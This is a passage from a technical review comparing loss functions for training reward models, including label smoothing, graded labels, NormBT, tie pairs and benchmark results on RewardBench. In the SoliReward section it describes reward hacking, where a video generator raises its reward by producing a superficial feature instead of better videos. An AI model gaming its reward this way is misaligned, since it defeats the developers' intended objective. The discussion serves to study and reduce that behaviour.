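Label smoothing gives the reward gap Δ a finite target. It treats each label as if a share α of raters had chosen the other response, so the slope of the loss is σ(Δ) − (1 − α), which reaches zero at Δ = log((1 − α)/α). With α = 0.1 the target is 2.2, and a policy with β = 0.5 multiplies the odds by at most 81. Above the target the slope is positive and training pulls the gap back down, so Xie and colleagues' description of smoothing as a uniform reduction in the strength of the updates holds only below the target.

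Christiano and colleagues use a similar remedy, which assumes that labelers sometimes choose at random, but it does not stop the reward gap from growing. It reduces the influence of labels that contradict the model, but the predicted probability of the winning answer still rises with the gap, so no finite gap is best for a pair with unanimous labels.

Smoothing uses the same α for a near-tie and an obvious win, and it shrinks reward gaps that were already right. If eight raters in ten prefer one answer and the dataset contains all their labels, smoothing with α at 0.1 lowers the best gap from 1.39 to 1.05.

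Graded labels set a separate target for each pair. With Liu and colleagues' value of 0.75 for "slightly better", the log-sigmoid loss is lowest at a reward gap of log 3, or 1.10, whereas the hinge loss kept the full margin. A plain "better" still counts as 1, so the reward gaps for the strongest preferences keep growing.

Their theory requires the grades to equal the population's preference probability on average. If 80% of people prefer a response, a rater with three options could record a tie 40% of the time and a win 60%, which averages 0.8. The variance of such a label is 0.06, compared with 0.16 when ties aren't allowed. The expected loss is the same in both cases, but the model needs fewer labels to average out the noise when ties are allowed. In their experiments, finer grades gave higher accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar data, and replacing some of the ordinary pairs with ties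 also helped.

The strength of a preference is different from the share of people who hold it. Everyone may agree that one answer is only slightly better, for instance because it has one fewer typo. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest telling annotators what share of the population each grade stands for. Annotators then have to estimate other people's opinions as well as give their own.

### Keeping the scores in range

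Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, attribute much of the poor generalisation of log-sigmoid reward models to the network's internal representation vectors, whose lengths become too widely spread during training. The last layer multiplies these vectors by its weights, so an unusually long one can produce an extreme score. The paper's remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, penalises a batch whose rewards do not sum to zero.

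The simplest penalty of this kind is λS², where S is the sum of all the scores in the batch. Its derivative with respect to each score is 2λS, so it pushes the preferred and rejected scores equally. If the scores could move freely, the penalty would fix their average without limiting the gap Δ between them. Scores of +50 and −50 sum to zero, as do +1 and −1. The penalty can restrain the gaps only through the shared weights, for example by discouraging a feature that gives a few responses in the batch extreme scores.

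Penalising each score separately limits the gap between two responses' scores. Adding (λ/2)r² to the loss for each response, where r is its score and λ is 0.01, makes the gap for a single pair with unanimous labels settle at about 3.9.

A reward model can also have a bounded output. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* gives each response a probability distribution over a fixed set of ratings. If the ratings run from 1 to 9, the average ratings of two responses can't differ by more than 8. Training only on pairwise choices still moves winners towards the top rating and losers towards the bottom, so good responses may end up tied at 9. The method can use extra labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to keep each response in the matching part of the scale.

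### Pairs that look alike

The growth is also uneven because updates increase with the distance D between the two responses' representations, as Xie and colleagues found. When they grouped pairs by reward gap, which kept the prediction error nearly constant within each group, the gradient still rose with D.

The effect on the gap is stronger still in the last layer. One update with step size η raises the gap by η · σ(−Δ) · D², because the weight change is proportional to D and its effect on the gap is also proportional to D. At equal gaps, a pair with ten times the distance D gains 100 times as much per update. Late in training, its gap is larger by log 100, or about 4.6, even if both pairs have equally clear winners.

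The correction described earlier, which Xie and colleagues call NormBT, multiplies the loss for each pair by

μ/(D + ε)

where μ is a running average of the distance and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training treats this factor as a fixed number and does not try to lower the loss by changing the distances. In the last layer, the pair that is ten times as far apart now gains 10 times as much per update instead of 100. The factor is always positive, so NormBT redistributes the growth among pairs but does not stop it.

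They compared NormBT with other versions of the loss by training two small language models on 80,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a collection of public preference datasets. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, in percent.

| Loss | gemma-2b-it: average | gemma-2b-it: reasoning | Llama-3.2-3B: average | Llama-3.2-3B: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log-sigmoid | 72.25 | 75.41 | 75.24 | 71.70 |
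| Margin inside | 71.23 | 72.98 | 74.15 | 69.97 |
| Weight outside | 72.53 | 78.09 | 74.84 | 72.81 |
| Label smoothing | 69.95 | 72.28 | 74.39 | 72.52 |
| NormBT | 73.57 | 80.71 | 76.96 | 76.93 |

NormBT has the highest average for both models, mostly because of the reasoning category. The plain loss's Llama average of 75.24 appears to be a mistake, since its four category scores average 74.70. If the average is 74.70, the outside weight is slightly ahead of the plain loss for both models instead of only one.

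Small differences between the versions mean little. Xie and colleagues compared NormBT with the plain loss again, using five random seeds and half the data. NormBT led by 1.46 points on average, with a standard error of 0.61, and by 5.16 points on reasoning, with a standard error of 2.13, so its advantage looks real. The ranking of the other versions is uncertain. Adding NormBT to label smoothing raised the Gemma average from 69.95 to 73.46. The batch-sum penalty scored 72.23, almost the same as the plain loss.

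NormBT can also amplify bad data. The model may represent two responses similarly because it has missed a decisive error, or because they are near-copies and the label is arbitrary. NormBT gives both kinds of pair more weight. Xie and colleagues removed pairs with identical ratings and warn that noisier datasets may need careful handling.

This comparison provides little evidence about reward growth, because RewardBench checks only the order of two scores and each model made a single pass through its data. Xie and colleagues also used the gemma models for best-of-N selection with up to 402 samples, and a larger reward model gave higher scores to NormBT's choices, but best-of-N selection also depends only on the order of scores.

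### Ties among good answers

*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect on later reinforcement learning, using reward models for AI-generated videos. Annotators marked each video as a pass or a fail, for example on whether the people in it looked deformed. Five annotators agreed on 77% of these judgements, but on only 55% of comparisons between two videos. The researchers then formed preference pairs by matching passing videos with failing ones, including videos made from different prompts.

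The log-sigmoid loss on these pairs keeps pushing the scores of passing videos further above those of failing ones, and no label limits the score gaps among passing videos. If a superficial feature is common among passing videos, the reward model may give very high scores to videos that have it and much lower scores to equally good videos that don't. A video generator trained on these scores can then raise its reward by producing that feature instead of better videos, which is a form of reward hacking.

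Lian and colleagues therefore added pairs of two passing videos, labelled as ties. The slope for these pairs is σ(Δ) − 0.5, so training pulls their scores together. They did not add pairs of failing videos, because one failure can be much worse than another. They then used each reward model to train the video generator HunyuanVideo.

| Training pairs for the reward model | Reward model accuracy | Generator's human fidelity (VBench2) | Generator's motion quality (VideoAlign) |
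|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 0.843 | −0.098 |
| Wins only | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| Wins and ties | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.330 |

The two reward models were almost equally accurate, but the generator's human fidelity improved about twice as much with the second. Its motion quality improved by 0.43 with the second model, compared with 0.27 with the first.

The reinforcement learning algorithm helps explain the difference. It generates a group of videos, subtracts the group's average reward from each video's reward and divides by the standard deviation. This cancels any growth that multiplies all rewards by the same factor, but an isolated high reward still stands out. In a group with rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the top video gets a normalised score of 1.73, compared with 1.34 when the rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Lian and colleagues found that ties reduced the normalised scores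 of the top-ranked videos, so a few outliers had less influence on training.

Shrinking every gap does not have the same benefit. Adding a term that trained the reward model to classify videos as passes or fails barely changed accuracy but reduced the reward margin from 3.72 to 2.97. After training, the generator scored only 0.115 on motion quality. These results suggest that a reward model should give good responses similar scores while leaving enough distance between good and bad ones for the policy to learn from. However, they come from a single video generator, and the motion-quality measure is itself a learned reward model.

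## Experiments that compare the losses

An ideal comparison of loss functions would change only the loss. It would train the same network on the same pairs with each loss, tune each loss's margin or scale, and repeat every run several times. Few published comparisons come close to this, and most measure only pairwise accuracy.

### Eight losses on the same pairs

In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-27B with eight loss functions on the same set of about 80,000 preference pairs. They published the results in October 2024, when their log-sigmoid model led the RewardBench leaderboard. The benchmark has four categories: Chat pairs a good answer with a bad one, Chat Hard pairs a great answer with a good one, Safety covers refusals of unsafe requests, and Reasoning covers mathematics and code. The table gives accuracy in percent.

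| Loss | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Log-sigmoid with a temperature | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| Focal | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Focal with a penalty on near-ties | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Tempered log | 92.9 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 |
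| Squared error on the gap | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Cross-entropy on each response | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

The log-sigmoid has the best average but does not lead in any category. Squared error beats it by 1.3 points on Safety and 0.6 on Reasoning, but trails it by 2.4 points on Chat Hard and 5.6 on Chat. Without the Chat category, the log-sigmoid would average 93.2, and the hinge and squared error would both average 93.0. The fixed target may explain this pattern. A refusal or a mathematical answer is usually either right or wrong, so one target gap suits most pairs, whereas chat answers differ by varying amounts. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

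The tempered log replaces the logarithm with a power of the predicted probability. With the negative setting that Liu and colleagues used, its slope on badly misranked pairs shrinks faster than the sigmoid loss's. This may be why it has the highest Chat score but scores 4 points below the log-sigmoid on Chat Hard, where a model is more likely to misrank pairs at first.

Liu and colleagues give no value for the margin m in the hinge and squared losses and report no search for a good one. The margin could matter a lot because weight decay hardly limited the scores. Weight decay shrank the weights by only about one part in a million over the roughly 1,280 updates. The effect of the margin therefore depended on how large the score gaps could grow in two passes through the data, and a better value might have improved the hinge result.

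They also report a single score for each loss, with no repeated runs, so half a point is a small lead. Xie and colleagues' five-seed NormBT comparison, on much smaller models, had a standard error of 0.61 points.

The RewardBench team later found that about 5,000 training prompts might overlap with the benchmark's prompts. The log-sigmoid scores in the table match those of the model Liu and colleagues trained before removing the affected pairs. Retraining with the log-sigmoid on the remaining 77,000 pairs unexpectedly raised the model's average to 94.3, with Reasoning up 2.0 points and Chat Hard down 1.5. Removing about 6% of the data changed the average as much as replacing the log-sigmoid with the hinge loss. The log-sigmoid is a sound default on this evidence, but the experiment doesn't establish that it beats a well-tuned hinge loss.

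### Classifying each response separately

The lowest score in the table belongs to a loss that ignores the reward gap. It treats the preferred response as a positive example and the rejected response as a negative one:

−log σ(r(x, y_w)) − log(1 − σ(r(x, y_l)))

Writing a for the preferred score and b for the rejected score, this equals

log(1 + e^(−a) + e^b + e^(−(a − b)))

The log-sigmoid loss contains only the 1 and the last term. The other two terms penalize a low preferred score and a high rejected score, regardless of the gap between them. The loss is therefore 4.02 when the preferred response scores 5 and the rejected one 4, which is the right order, but only 1.49 when they score −0.1 and 0.1, which is the wrong order.

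Cross-entropy has the highest Safety score of all eight losses, and its Chat accuracy is 74.9%. The difference between safety and chat pairs helps to explain these scores. In most safety pairs, one response refuses and the other complies, so a model can label each response without seeing the other. In a chat pair, the rejected answer may be good and lose only because the other is better, and training then lowers the score of a good answer.

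Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) found almost the opposite in more than 12,000 training runs, reported in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, an earlier version of their *Rethinking Reward Modeling* paper. They argue that a model can put a pair in the wrong order only if it misclassifies at least one of the two responses. The ranking error therefore can't exceed the sum of the error rates on preferred and rejected responses, and an ordinary classifier can serve as a reward model.

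They tested this with responses from six language models. They converted each prompt and response into an embedding, a fixed list of numbers, and trained three types of small reward model on the embeddings. One was a neural network trained with the log-sigmoid loss. The other two classified each response separately, using a similar neural network or a set of decision trees. Existing "golden" reward models replaced human raters, both for labelling the training pairs and for scoring the response that each trained model picked from 500 candidates.

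The classifiers generally picked better responses than the log-sigmoid and lost less quality as the share of wrong labels rose from 5% to 38%, but the log-sigmoid did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. At one fixed noise setting, the classifiers did better with anywhere from 5,000 to 40,000 labels.

The simulated rater chose the better response with probability σ(bΔ), where Δ is the difference in golden reward and b sets the rater's accuracy. This is exactly the Bradley–Terry model with a temperature of 1/b, so a wrong assumption about the raters does not explain the log-sigmoid's poor results here. Limited data is a more likely cause. Lee and colleagues showed for linear models that taking differences between responses can increase the variance of an estimate.

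Label quality may account for part of the conflict with the Skywork result. Nearly three-quarters of the Skywork pairs come from the Magpie datasets, which were built by scoring five responses to each prompt with an existing reward model and pairing the highest with the lowest. Such pairs tend to differ clearly, so fewer labels should be wrong by that model's standard. Randomly sampled pairs are harder to label. Sun and colleagues calculate that if rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1/b, raters label 67.5% of random pairs correctly. With ten times the variance, they label 84.3% correctly, but the remaining 15.7% is still above the 10% error rate below which the log-sigmoid won.

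The models also differed. Liu and colleagues trained a large language model, so the loss could change how it represented responses. Sun and colleagues kept the embeddings fixed to isolate the effect of the reward model. Their result is most relevant to developers who train a small scoring model on existing embeddings with noisy labels.

Separate classification is at less of a disadvantage when the labels describe each response on its own. The correctness of a solution to a mathematics problem, for example, does not depend on which solution it is compared with. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) trains a reward model to recognise correct solutions, using cross-entropy on each one. The pairwise log-sigmoid loss and a hinge loss on individual scores also did well in best-of-N selection and sometimes beat cross-entropy.

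### Ratings against choices

A fair comparison between squared error on ratings and the log-sigmoid on choices needs both kinds of label for the same responses. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both for *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Each pair of responses to a prompt went to three to five annotators, who rated the helpfulness of each response on a five-point scale, then chose the better one and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better.

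The annotators' choices contained information that their ratings lacked. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. In early experiments, the researchers turned differences in ratings into preference pairs, and models trained on those pairs with the log-sigmoid loss were comparatively weak.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on each kind of label. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, in percent. The weight and the margin both equal the preference's strength, which ranges from 1 to 3.

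| Training | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Log-sigmoid | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Log-sigmoid, margin inside | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Log-sigmoid, weight outside | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Ratings first, then weighted log-sigmoid | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

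Squared error on ratings beats the plain log-sigmoid by 1.5 points, but the plain log-sigmoid uses only the direction of each preference. Weighting each pair by the strength of the preference reduces the difference to 0.3. Wang and colleagues conclude that it matters little whether the labels are ratings or choices, as long as the method uses all the information in them. However, the version with the margin inside uses the same strengths and averages only 91.5, so how a loss uses the information also matters.

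Training on ratings first and then continuing with the weighted log-sigmoid gave the best result. The other two log-sigmoid versions also scored higher when they started from the ratings model, at 92.7 and 93.0, but neither improved on the ratings model's own 93.0. Extrapolating the change in the model's weights between the two stages raised the best score to 94.1. The researchers tried nearly 30 extrapolation factors, so some of this gain may be luck.

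The experiment is a limited test of how the losses handle disagreement between annotators, because filtering removed most of the contested pairs, where the losses should differ most. For each pair, the researchers kept the three most similar judgements. They dropped the 10% of tasks where even these differed widely, and then the pairs whose average preference rounded to zero, which made up 22% of the samples. Agreement between annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.489 to 0.878, and 6,766 training pairs remained.

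### Training on ratings and choices together

Zhang and colleagues trained the two-output network described earlier on both kinds of label at once. They measured this joint model's accuracy and tested whether it was better at guiding a policy.

For this test they trained gemma-2B-it on the Skywork pairs and on HelpSteer2 ratings, keeping only rated responses that also appeared in the pairs, so the joint model was trained on additional labels but no additional responses. They then used prompts from a different collection, Unified-Feedback, to test the reward model on unfamiliar material. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on that collection served as the judge.

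The joint model led to higher judged scores than the plain log-sigmoid model, both in reinforcement learning with PPO and in best-of-N selection with up to 405 samples. Its pairwise output alone worked about as well as the average of both outputs, which suggests that the ratings had improved the part of the network that both outputs share. Averaging the scores of two separately trained models was less successful, and in best-of-N selection it did worse than the log-sigmoid model alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of the separate ratings model.

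As with the accuracy gains, the improvement may come from the extra labels and not from squared error.

### Results beyond the benchmark

*MASPRM* (2025) compares log-sigmoid and squared-error losses by how often the resulting reward models lead to correct answers. The reward model scores the intermediate states of several language-model agents working on a problem together, and a tree search uses these scores to decide which attempts to continue. Using data from the same search runs, one version learned from pairs of states with the log-sigmoid loss, and another learned a numerical value for each state with squared error.

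The log-sigmoid version produced more correct final answers on all four test datasets. Its lead ranged from 0.3 to 4.3 percentage points with a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model and from 0.3 to 9.6 points with a 7-billion-parameter one. The squared error applied to individual states instead of gaps, so the result combines the effect of the loss with the effect of comparing states. The result is strong evidence for the pairwise method in this kind of search, but weaker evidence against squared error on the gap.

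*MASPRM* compares per-answer squared-error and cross-entropy losses for reward models that judge only finished answers. Cross-entropy always matched or beat squared error, with a lead of at most 0.8 points. Here too, each label described a single answer, so a pairwise loss had less potential benefit.

*CompassJudger-2* (2025) adds different preference losses to the training of a language model that judges answers. A margin loss generalised best on three of four datasets, ahead of the DPO loss and a version with a temperature. But the model writes out its judgements instead of assigning reward scores, so the ranking of losses may not carry over to an ordinary reward model.

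Wang and colleagues also trained policies directly with DPO, using the plain, margin and weighted versions of the log-sigmoid loss. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the three policies scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9. These differences are much smaller than the 95% confidence intervals, which were about 3 points either way. All three policies scored lower than the model they started from, which scored 55.7, but they did better than it on two other benchmarks.

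The reinforcement learning method and its settings made a much larger difference. With the same combined reward model, which scored 94.1 on RewardBench, PPO produced a policy that scored 58.6 on Arena Hard, and the simpler REINFORCE algorithm produced one that scored 85.0. A comparison of reward-model losses by policy quality would need to hold the method and settings fixed, or preferably tune them for each reward model.

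### Implicit rewards: tuning the scale

Tang and colleagues compared six losses for training policies directly on preferences: log-sigmoid, hinge, squared, squared hinge, exponential and Savage. For each loss, they tuned β, which sets the scale of the implicit reward, over a wide range of values.

In a controlled test, an 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled a dataset of summary comparisons. The researchers then trained small T5 language models on the new labels for 20,000 steps. At regular intervals, the preference model judged the T5 models' summaries against those of a strong fixed policy. As each T5 model moved away from its starting policy, its win rate rose and then fell. The peak win rate was about the same for every loss and occurred at a similar KL divergence from the starting policy.

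The best value of β, however, was about 1 for the squared and squared hinge losses and closer to 10 for most of the others. Testing every loss at the same β would have favoured those that work best near that value.

Part of this difference follows from the shape of the losses near zero. For a small gap u, a smooth loss f is approximately

f(0) + f′(0)u + ½f″(0)u²

This has the same shape as a squared loss with its target at −f′(0)/f″(0). For the log-sigmoid, f′(0) is −1/2 and f″(0) is 1/4, so the target is 2, compared with 1 for the squared loss in this test. Under this approximation, the log-sigmoid needs a β twice as large to keep the policy equally close to the reference model, but in the experiment the factor was closer to ten. The approximation holds only near the reference model. Further away, the log-sigmoid keeps widening the gap, while the squared loss pushes it back.

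A second test used the original human labels, and a prompted PaLM-2 model judged 2,000 summaries. Every loss did best with β between 0.1 and 1, and the peak win rates were again similar across losses. Changing β affected the win rate more than changing the loss did.

These results are reassuring for anyone who has already tuned a method, but the tests could have missed small differences. Each evaluation in the controlled test used 256 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points. The test also covered only summarisation with small models. The researchers trained policies directly, so the results do not establish how separate reward models would compare, especially on pairs with unanimous labels.

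### A 99.7% accuracy that needs care

*Mind the Gap* reports much larger differences between losses. It trained Llama-3-8B on HH-RLHF with a margin of 1.0, updating only a small set of added weights to limit the model's capacity. After 550 steps, accuracy was 71.6% for the log-sigmoid, 94.5% for the squared loss and 99.7% for a cubic hinge. These are averages over five runs, with standard deviations of about 1 point or less, so chance cannot explain the differences.

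The description of the experiment does not state whether the test pairs were held out from training. It also does not state whether a pair counts as correct whenever its gap is positive or only when the gap exceeds the margin. The results support different conclusions depending on these details.

The 99.7% is more plausibly training accuracy. A model could predict 99.7% of held-out choices only if human preferences were almost perfectly predictable, but InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. *Mind the Gap* also reports accuracies of 72% to 77% for DPO on test pairs from another dataset, UltraFeedback. If the 99.7% is training accuracy, the model trained with the cubic hinge fitted nearly every label, including any that were wrong.

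Such a fit is unsurprising given the slopes of the losses. If the cubic hinge is max(0, 1 − Δ)³, its slope is 9 times as large at a gap of −2 as at a gap of 0. The ratio is 3 for the squared loss and only 1.3 for the log-sigmoid with the same margin. The cubic hinge therefore concentrates training on the pairs that the model fits worst. This supports the paper's claim that steep losses enforce a margin more effectively, but it doesn't show that they predict people's preferences better.

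The UltraFeedback experiment is more informative because it uses a test split. It compares DPO with SimPO, which has a fixed margin and no reference model, and with SA-DPO, which uses the paper's meaning-based margin. The researchers tuned SimPO's margin and gave SA-DPO the same average margin.

| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses far apart in meaning | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
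| Responses close in meaning | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| Most ambiguous fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |

SA-DPO led on every group in every five-run average, and it also led on a second dataset with a different language model. A small ranking model ranked its responses above DPO's in 58.5% of comparisons on 200 prompts. The standard error is about 3.5 points, so the advantage is probably real but its size is uncertain. The results support adjusting the margin to the pair, but the experiments don't compare log-sigmoid, hinge and squared losses, and SimPO differs from DPO in more than its margin.

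A smaller test raises doubt about the explanation for these gains. The researchers trained on 100 pairs of near-synonyms, which SA-DPO is supposed to separate less strongly. DPO's loss stalled at 0.17, while SA-DPO's fell to 0.003. The researchers present this as a success, but a log-sigmoid loss approaches zero only if the gap becomes large. The reported gap was about 1.70 for DPO and 6.32 for SA-DPO, so SA-DPO pushed the near-synonyms further apart.

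### What pairwise accuracy misses

Pairwise accuracy depends only on how a reward model orders the responses to each prompt. The table shows three reward models that rank the same three responses perfectly. The policy starts with equal probability on each response and then reaches the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence at β = 0.5.

| Scores for A, B and C | Pairwise accuracy | Policy's probabilities for A, B and C |
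|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 100% | 87%, 12%, 2% |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 100% | 40%, 33%, 27% |
| 2, 1.9, 0 | 100% | 54%, 45%, 1% |

Multiplying the scores in the second row by 10, or dividing β by 10, gives the policy in the first row. Rescaling cannot make the third row match the first, because the relative distances between the scores differ. Accuracy does not measure either kind of difference. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) adds that policy training can magnify errors that look minor in the reward model.

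Accuracy doesn't measure overconfidence either. Suppose two reward models each rank 80 of 100 held-out pairs correctly. The first scores the two responses in every pair 1.39 apart, so it gives the higher-scored response an 80% chance of being preferred, which matches its accuracy. The second scores them 5 apart, so it gives that response a 99.3% chance. The average log-sigmoid loss is 0.50 for the first model and 1.01 for the second.

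Comparing held-out log-sigmoid losses would show this difference, but it would unfairly penalize models trained with a hinge or squared loss, because the scale of their scores depends on the margin or target. A developer could first tune each model's temperature on one set of held-out choices, then compare the losses on another set. Any remaining difference would reflect the order of the scores and the relative distances between them. Each test pair would need several raters to show clearly whether a model distinguishes a 55% preference from a 95% one.

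Models with similar accuracies can give scores in very different ranges. Wang and colleagues' ratings model usually gives scores between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. On the RewardBench responses, their best log-sigmoid model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7. They recommend the ratings model for filtering training data because a fixed cut-off is meaningful on its scale.

Benchmark accuracy also depends on who labelled the test pairs. Wang and colleagues' best model scored 5.7 points below the Skywork log-sigmoid model on Chat Hard. It was at most 2.2 points behind on the parts labelled by people, but 10.8 to 19.2 points behind on the parts labelled by GPT-4. The Skywork training data include pairs labelled by GPT-4, so the Skywork model's lead may partly reflect agreement with GPT-4's labelling patterns. A half-point difference between losses is small compared with this effect.

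Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, but a reward model with high average pairwise accuracy can still select a bad response. Suppose a reward model ranks 500 responses perfectly, except that it puts the worst one first. It misranks only 499 of the 124,750 pairs, for an accuracy of 99.6%, but best-of-500 selection returns the worst response. Sun and colleagues' test would catch this error because it evaluates the response the model picks.

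After Liu and colleagues filtered their data further and added new pairs, their 27-billion-parameter reward model scored 96.8 on RewardBench, 3 points above the version they had released. They held the new model back for testing in reinforcement learning because they could not tell whether the higher score meant a better reward signal or overfitting to the benchmark.
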